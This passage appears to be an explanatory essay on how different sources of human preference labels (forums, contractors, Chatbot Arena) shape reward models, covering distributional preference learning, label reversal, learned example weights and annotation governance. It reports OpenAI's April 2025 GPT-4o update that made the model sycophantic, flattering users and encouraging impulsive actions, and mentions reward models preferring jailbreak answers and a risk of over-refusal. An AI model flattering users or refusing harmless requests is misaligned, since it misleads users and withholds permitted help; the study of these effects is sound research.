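If the differences between raters affect every answer in the same random way, the ranking by Borda count still matches the ranking by average benefit. Developers assume something like this when they treat disagreement as noise. A norm about jokes breaks the assumption because it affects some answers much more than others.

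The example also assumes that raters always choose the answer they prefer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) models each user's choices with a separate Bradley-Terry formula, so users with stronger preferences choose more consistently. If the benefits above are the scores in that formula, forum voters choose the joke over the plain answer almost every time, while contractors choose the plain answer over the joke only 73% of the time. In an equal mix, the joke's Borda score rises to 0.66 and the plain answer's falls to 0.52. The joke then wins if forum voters supply more than about 36% of the labels.

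How consistently people choose can therefore indicate how much they care, but only up to a point. A voter who gets a benefit of 10 from the joke already chooses it almost every time, so one who gets 100 can hardly choose it more consistently.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and replaces the usual formula with

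P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts its input to a probability using the bell curve. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

In an equal mix of forum and contractor labels, the joke wins half its comparisons with each rival, while the plain answer always beats the formal one. A model that gives each answer a single score can't represent this. Its best fit is about 0.76 for the plain answer, 0 for the joke and −0.76 for the formal one, which wrongly implies that the plain answer beats the joke 68% of the time. A model that also predicts a spread for each score can come very close to all three win rates by giving the joke a wide spread and the other two narrow ones. The developer can see from the wide spread that people disagree about the joke.

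The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and estimated how much of the variation in scores the text explains. With the version that predicts a mean and standard deviation, the text explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for both together. The lower figure for the mixed labels shows that the method can detect a hidden difference in what raters were judging.

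They also collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The table shows how often a reward model preferred the harmful answer and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The spread results are for the version with ten scores.

| Labels and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
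|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the spread | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, which it should exceed 99% of the time. Predicting the range didn't help by itself. A helpful but harmful answer can score well on average, but its score near the bottom of the range is poor because some labels penalise harm. These results come from reward models alone, so they don't show how a chatbot trained with the method would behave.

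This caution is more appropriate for jailbreaks than for jokes. In the example with three answers, judging by the bottom 1% would reject the joke even if the forum supplied 90% of the labels, because the contractors' objections would still determine its worst case. If the rule were applied to every disagreement about style, it would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes, which could easily be bland.

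The spread also doesn't show who disagrees. A joke that forum voters love and contractors hate could have the same spread as one that divides people within each group. The method still has the problem with average benefit, because it learns from the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the predicted spread matches the real one.

### When the prompt reveals the source

In the HH-RLHF experiment, reward models trained on the original data could distinguish ordinary requests from attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and they scored the answers accordingly. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective, so that the models could no longer infer from a prompt which objective its labels followed.

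In 2022, Bai and colleagues suspected that reward models might first classify a prompt and then score the answers by the matching standard. They trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the split between helpfulness and harmlessness labels in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other, so the two objectives were in conflict. Models trained on a mixture could learn both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Increasing the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in a model with 52 billion.

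So a reward model that can infer a label's source from the prompt can learn several norms. In the example, w would then be the forum's share of the labels for each kind of prompt rather than for the whole dataset. If forum voters supply 90% of the labels on baking questions and 10% on job applications, the joke can get the higher score on baking questions and the lower score on job applications. The average matters most for prompts that could have come from any source. Giving every source the same prompts would make comparisons between them fairer, but the prompt would no longer indicate the source unless the developer added the source's name.

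The clues to a source can be subtle. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* examined reward models trained on English conversations from Community Alignment. The models did unusually badly on new participants with at most a secondary school education, though they could learn such people's choices when these were in the training data. These participants' prompts didn't differ noticeably from others' in topic or English proficiency, but almost all of the participants came from the second wave of recruitment. The researchers think the models had picked up something about the group from its prompts and choices. What the models learned didn't carry over to new people in the group, so it was closer to memorising particular labels than to learning a norm.

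### What happens to conflicting labels

The same study measured memorisation directly. The researchers trained a small reward model, with one billion parameters, on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and did the same for Community Alignment. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. Memorisation is

average P(rater's choice) when trained on the pair − average P(rater's choice) when not

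If the models give the rater's choice a 90% chance after seeing the pair in training and 40% otherwise, the score is 0.5.

In PRISM, the models tended to make moderate predictions on pairs with partisan answers about politically charged subjects, whether or not they had trained on those pairs. They apparently remained unsure, as they would if they were averaging over people who disagree. One might have expected the most memorisation here, because no general rule fits conflicting labels. The evidence is tentative, and groups of pairs differed much less in Community Alignment.

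Memorisation was strongest for pairs on which people had a clear preference. In PRISM, this was partly because the model was trained to give a larger gap in reward when a participant had scored the two responses very differently. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment without that adjustment.

On new pairs, the models tended to give higher scores to longer answers and answers that complied with the request, so they also had to memorise the cases where a rater chose a short answer or a refusal. If the same happens when developers mix sources, a norm that conflicts with these tendencies could affect scores on prompts from the training data but not on new ones. The study didn't test this, because it trained on each dataset separately. It also trained the models for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best predictions, so they probably memorised more than a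 well-tuned reward model would.

### One source at a time, and several together

Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets by training the same language model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, on each one separately with direct preference optimisation. They then tested the abilities and safety of each resulting model. The table includes the contractor, forum and arena datasets most relevant to comparing sources.

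| Training data | Pairs used | Safety | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.6 |
| Reddit votes | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 62.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 56.7 |

Arena votes improved instruction following more than the Reddit or contractor labels, but they greatly reduced safety. The safety tests covered toxic text and whether the model refuses dangerous requests while answering harmless ones. Ivison and colleagues suggest that arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers, which fits the votes against refusals that Movva and colleagues found. The Reddit dataset was about 24 times the size of the 2023 arena dataset but barely changed the safety score, so a source's influence depends on how strongly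 its labels favour a behaviour as well as on its size.

The training method also mattered. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on the 2023 arena votes and then used it for reinforcement learning, safety fell only to 79.4. One possible reason is that direct preference optimisation trains on the winning arena answers, including unsafe ones, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and this model started out fairly safe.

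They also trained reward models on a mixture of six datasets, including HH-RLHF and votes from Stack Exchange, and compared them with reward models trained only on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. At 13 billion parameters, the mixture raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the language model trained with that reward model averaged 61.6 across all the tests, compared with 62.2 when the reward model used UltraFeedback alone. At 70 billion parameters, the mixture raised the language model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 26.7% to 31.6% but reduced its accuracy on maths problems from 58.0% to 51.5%.

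A better score for the reward model therefore didn't guarantee a better language model. The experiment is weaker evidence about clashing norms, because the mixture left out both Reddit and arena votes. The language models are also long out of date, and newer ones may respond differently to the same votes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also keep sources separate and combine their reward signals during training. OpenAI does this. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

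OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with other changes. In its early assessment, these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Adding reward signals differs from pooling labels because the size of each score difference counts. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. The flattering answer wins once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the total weight. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights. OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that the model's memory of past conversations may have contributed in some cases, so the episode can't show how much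 the thumbs signal mattered.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. If users rate agreeable answers more highly, a more agreeable model will tend to do well in the trial too.

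## Choosing, correcting and weighting sources

Developers who don't want the average that their mix of sources produces can leave out a source, reverse particular labels, give some examples more weight, or train a model that treats each group or person differently. Each remedy favours some people's judgement over other people's, though with the more technical ones it can be hard to see whose.

### Matching a source to a use

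Anyone who chooses a source assumes its raters are good judges of whatever the product is for. Reddit has plenty of votes on jokes that someone could use to build a joke-writing tool, but people wrote those jokes, and the predictor Tikhonov and Ivanov trained on them did little better than guessing on the machine-written jokes in Humor Arena. A few thousand votes on jokes by models would probably be more useful than a much larger number on jokes by people. Li and colleagues also caution that upvotes can indicate what is popular in one place rather than what is desirable.

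None of the general-purpose sources suits a medical assistant. Arena visitors vote against cautious answers, HH-RLHF's contractors marked down uncertainty, and the paid raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors in confident answers. The developer needs labels from people, such as clinicians, who can recognise a wrong dose and have time to check the correct one. But clinicians may not be the best judges of whether a patient would understand the answer.

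Before paying for labels, developers can check which preferences their answer pairs can reveal. The method of Movva and colleagues finds a dataset's measurable preferences from the answers alone, so a developer can run it on unlabelled pairs to list the traits on which they differ. Skipping this step could be expensive. Only about 1% of PRISM's pairs differ in humour, so a developer who wanted 600 informative choices about jokes from a similar dataset would have to buy labels for about 60,000 pairs. It would be cheaper to change how the models write the answers, for instance by asking for one reply with a joke and one without. However, the method looks for the most common contrasts, so it may miss a rare but important one.

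### Reversing labels the developer rejects

Sometimes a feedback source is useful overall but rewards one unwanted behavior. Training on Arena votes improves instruction following but makes models less safe, and Movva and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of safety while keeping the improvement. They ranked the Arena's response pairs by how strongly they showed the refusal feature, then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them. They trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the data with and without these swaps and tested it on RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25% on the safety questions.

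The reward model's safety accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 of them reversed. The original score was so far below guessing that it suggests the model had learned to score unsafe answers higher. Its accuracy on other abilities, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. The test doesn't show how a chatbot trained with this reward model would behave.

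The same reversals change the arena's rankings. When the researchers recalculated the scores, those of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. On the arena's scale, a model that gains 112 points should win about 66% of the time against a model it was previously tied with.

Reversing a label replaces the visitor's judgement with the developer's. The visitors nearly always wanted the unsafe answer, so their votes weren't mistakes. A company can have good reasons to overrule them, but the corrected data then reflect the company's policy on refusals, and the ranking no longer measures what visitors like. Deleting the pairs would have been milder, because the reward model would have learned nothing from them instead of learning the opposite.

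The method also depends on the feature identifying the right pairs. The feature's highest values mark correct refusals of toxic requests, but a developer who included pairs with lower values might reverse votes against refusals of harmless requests, and so teach the reward model to refuse too much.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes another way to find suspect labels, which is to score the pairs in several public datasets with an independent reward model and flag those in which the rejected answer scored higher. This seems reasonable for code, where errors are fairly easy to notice. For matters of taste it is close to circular, because a reward model trained on contractors' labels would presumably flag a forum's votes for jokes as mistakes.

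### Learning how much each example should count

A developer can reverse labels only after identifying the unwanted habit. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) avoid this step in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* by learning a weight for every training example. The developer supplies a small set of trusted labels, called the target set, and the method searches for the weights that make a reward model predict those labels best.

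Ordinary training adds up the penalties for all the preference pairs. Driss and colleagues multiply each penalty by a weight that starts at 1:

weighted loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ

After a stretch of training, they measure the reward model's average loss on the target set. They then calculate, for every training pair, how that loss would have changed if the pair had counted slightly more. This number is called a metagradient. It is an ordinary derivative, but the calculation has to run backwards through the training steps that connect the weight to the resulting model. Each weight then changes a little:

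new weight = max(0, old weight − η × metagradient)

where η is a small step size. A pair that made the target predictions worse loses weight, and one that improved them gains weight. Training continues with the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 forum voters choose a joke over a plain answer, but only 27 of 100 contractors do. With equal numbers of labels and equal weights, the reward model predicts that the joke wins 50% of the time. Halving the weight of the forum labels lowers this to about 42%. If the target labels come from contractors, the target loss keeps falling as the forum's weight falls, until forum votes on this question have zero weight. If the target labels come from the forum, the contractors' votes drop to zero weight instead. Because the method weights each pair, not each source, it could discard a forum's votes on jokes and keep its votes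 on how to bake bread.

The main experiments used 155,577 arena votes. For one target set, Driss and colleagues used labels on science, maths and coding questions, which they call STEM. Without weighting, the reward model had a loss of 0.663 on separate STEM test pairs. Giving every answer a 50% chance would produce a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little about these choices from the arena votes. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the preferred answer from 52% to about 57%.

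In a separate comparison, learned weights also did better than methods that score the training examples and discard the worst. Their loss was 0.578, against 0.619 for the best of those methods. When some of these methods discarded most of the data, the remaining votes leaned towards longer answers. A developer who prunes a dataset to improve its quality could therefore unintentionally strengthen a preference for length.

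The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash relabel the arena's pairs, and its choices matched the visitors' 68% of the time. They combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 of these synthetic ones. The mixture beat either kind alone when it was weighted, but otherwise did no better than the human labels alone. Weighting also undid most of the damage from adding votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the site.

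Four of the seven authors work at Arena, which benefits if developers can make better use of noisy votes. But the gains appeared in several settings. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also improved reward models with up to seven billion, and a simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text worked on votes that weren't used to develop it.

### Who chooses the target set

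Driss and colleagues present weighting as a way to reduce subjective decisions about which data are good. Weighting spares the developer from judging individual examples, but the choice of target set then determines which examples count as good.

Some of the STEM labels came from the Scale AI annotators who worked on HelpSteer3, and others came from pairs of maths solutions in which one was correct. Fitting these labels better moves a reward model away from the arena's norms towards those of a managed workforce and, for maths, towards correctness.

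A second target set, called Expert, contains arena votes on sophisticated, specialised questions, which make up about 5.5% of the arena's data. The name describes the questions rather than the people voting. Targeting this set may help a reward model with difficult questions, but the labels still reflect the judgement of arena visitors.

In another experiment, Driss and colleagues used the arena's own ranking of AI models as the target. They chose weights so that the average reward for each model's answers would rank the models in the same order as visitors' votes. Across nine tests on models left out of training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The same method can thus move a reward model closer to arena visitors' preferences or further from them, depending on the target.

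A few labels can have a lot of influence. One test used 33,000 arena votes and a supply of STEM pairs. Setting aside only 250 of the STEM pairs to choose the weights, and training on the rest, gave the lowest test loss at every supply size tested. If two or three people had labelled those 250 pairs, their habits could have affected the weight given to thousands of other people's votes.

The method also has limits that matter for norms. Weights can't fall below zero, so weighting can remove a vote's influence but can't reverse the vote the way Movva and colleagues did. If nearly all arena votes on refusals favour the unsafe answer, there are few votes for the safe answer to give more weight. And if the target set contains no jokes, it provides no direct evidence of how to weight votes on jokes, so any change in their weights will be a side effect.

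### Giving the reward model the source's name

Weighting towards one target still produces one set of norms. A developer who thinks each source is right about its own community's norms can keep them separate by adding the source's name to the reward model's input. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ComPO* with about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits. They trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name before the question and measured how often each model picked the comment with more votes.

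| Subject | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The subreddit's name helped everywhere, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points. The question often reveals the subreddit, and then the name adds little. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this when they trained language models on the same data. The name helped less when a classifier could confidently guess the subreddit from the question.

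The effect on those language models was clearer. They asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit, and it chose the answer from the model that was given the subreddit's name 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. When they gave that model the name of a random subreddit instead, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with answers written for the correct subreddit. Human judges also preferred the model given the correct name, choosing its answers 46.5% of the time and the other model's 37.1%, with the rest ties, though not consistently on history.

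These judges were guessing how other people would vote, and 42% of them were new to the subreddit they judged, so the model matched outsiders' idea of a community, which may differ from what its members like. The language model, Llama 2, is also long out of date. *CommunityBench* (2026) offers a way to test newer ones. In one of its tasks, built from Reddit data, a model is given a question, some possible answers and how a community's preferences divided among them, and has to pick the community from a list.

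The developer still has to decide which community's name to supply when an ordinary user asks a question. If the developer uses the user's own community, the model may give answers that the group already approves of. Kumar and colleagues warn that this could reinforce echo chambers and exclude members who disagree with their community's majority.

### Separate models and personal settings

A stricter way to separate sources is to train one reward model for each. Park and colleagues did this for their subreddits, starting each model from DialogRPT, which had already been trained on a much larger collection of Reddit comments. Starting from an already trained model is sensible for small communities, whose own votes may be too few for a model to learn how conversations work.

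A single reward model can also contain several specialised parts, with a router that selects which ones to use. *PrefMoE* (2026) tests this approach on simulated control tasks, holding the number of preference pairs fixed while increasing the number of annotators. With 10 annotators, the routed model did about as well as a rival that processed everyone's preferences together, and with 100 it did considerably better. The result supports the approach, but disagreements about how a simulated robot should move may have a simpler structure than disagreements about humour.

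Developers can even adjust a reward model to each person, although this could let people's politics determine what the model tells them. Movva and colleagues therefore personalised only the preference for prose or lists, the trait on which Community Alignment's annotators disagreed most. They estimated the average preference from the less active half of the annotators, then adjusted it for each of the more active annotators using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations.

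This improved predictions of the same people's other choices by up to 1.1% in AUC. Choosing conversations whose answers differed most in format achieved more with fewer examples. The gain is small, and methods that personalise everything might achieve more, but the developer couldn't easily tell what they had personalised. The selective method lets each person decide how answers should look, and the developer still chooses which traits people can control.

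### Letting people correct what a model infers

A label doesn't show why a rater chose an answer, so inferences about the rater's reasons can be wrong. This is how Community Alignment's raters came to look hostile to sustainability. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way for people to correct such inferences in plain language.

In their method, a language model compares many pairs of options, such as films, and lists reasons to choose each one. It then condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions (10 for films, including emotional depth and humour). The researchers link each dimension to a direction in the numbers that represent the options. A preference model restricted to these directions cannot use the thousands of other differences between two films to explain a choice.

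After each choice, the participant sees three provisional inferences, such as that they love humour or aren't into suspense. In one version of the experiment, participants accept or remove each inference. In the other, they can change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The preference model then fits the participant's choices while staying close to the corrected inferences.

In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, making 20 choices each. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to accuracy in predicting choices not used for fitting. The first row shows the gain over the same number of random directions, and the other rows show the gain over named dimensions alone.

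| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Participants accept or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Participants change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the improvement came from using meaningful dimensions, before participants corrected anything. Accepting or removing inferences did not improve predictions for films, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes. People can evidently approve of a description of themselves that doesn't help predict their choices. PRISM's participants showed a similar gap between their stated priorities and their ratings.

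Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, such as conciseness and emotional resonance, but did not run an experiment on those answers. The dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. If the method can be made to work for chatbot answers, a rater who turned down an eco-friendly outfit could remove the inference that they dislike sustainability before a reward model learned it. This assumes that raters know their own reasons, and the film results give some cause to doubt that.

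### Panels, experts and written principles

None of these techniques settles who ought to decide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgement, or they can provide evidence about facts, including what a community thinks. They can also have authority, meaning their decision counts because of whom they represent, even when the developer disagrees.

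The argument for a representative panel is that it has an authority specialists lack. No specialist can certify how a chatbot used by millions should talk about abortion, so there is some reason to let a fair sample of the public decide. The panel has to be random or representative, and the company has to agree to follow its decisions. Removing members who disagree with the company, or with one another, would defeat the purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also warns that a company could advertise its raters' independence while keeping control, and so appear to have handed over responsibility for harm when it is still responsible.

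On questions of fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, raters' judgments are useful as evidence, so their knowledge matters more than how well they represent the population. That knowledge doesn't always come with formal qualifications. People in a particular situation may recognise a harm that outsiders miss, and a proportional sample could include too few of them to affect the result. Expert labels also have a practical drawback. When a doctor picks the more accurate of two answers, the reward model learns from that answer's tone as well as its accuracy.

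Written principles have the advantage that people can read them and object. Anthropic's 2023 documentation for Claude 2, cited in *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), contrasted the "explicit values" in its constitution with values that human feedback determines implicitly. In the constitutional approach, an AI model judges answers by the written principles. But the model has to interpret a principle such as "be polite", and its sense of politeness comes partly from its training text, so unwritten norms still affect its judgments. Principles may also miss much of what people enjoy. The written criteria that Spangher and colleagues tested only partly captured Reddit users' taste in stories. Someone also has to write the principles, although a representative group can do so, as in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI.

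*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends dividing the judgement into parts and choosing suitable people for each, which seems better than having one group decide everything. For a medical assistant, clinicians could judge accuracy, patients could judge clarity and tone, and a published policy could cover dangerous requests. An ordinary preference pair has only one label, so it can't record these judgements separately. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) suggests collecting ratings and example answers as well as comparisons, partly because comparisons tend to favour the more assertive answer. Separate questions can still produce uninformative replies, as in HUMAINE, where many comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in ties.

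### What a dataset should record

All these remedies depend on information that developers often don't publish. Chalkidis examined public documents about six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, most recently in September 2025. The companies were fairly open about how annotators compared answers, but said little about how they selected and trained them. OpenAI's documents gave details of hiring for InstructGPT, but not for GPT-4 or its successors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, in which a narrow or undisclosed choice of respondents can bias the result.

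The same details matter for AI judges, which developers often check against human judgments. Jha found that three such judges agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with its experts, so the agreement rate depends on which people a developer asks. The answer format mattered even more, as one judge reached the same verdict only 47% of the time when Jha had it answer with a bare digit instead of in a structured format.

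Detailed records can threaten privacy, since even the name of a subreddit may reveal a rater's beliefs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes telling participants that nobody should be able to trace the data back to them, and the resulting dataset still lets researchers compare one annotator's choices with another's. A useful dataset would include:

- every individual label, with a code that identifies the same rater throughout without giving a name
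- how the raters were found, screened and paid, and which company managed them
- the full instructions, including later changes and answers to raters' questions, with a picture of the screen they used
- who or what wrote the prompts and answers, and any limits on length or subject
- the date of each label and, for forum votes, the moderation rules at the time
- the model, prompt and output format behind any label from an AI judge
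- which labels the developer dropped, reversed or reweighted, and who labelled any target set
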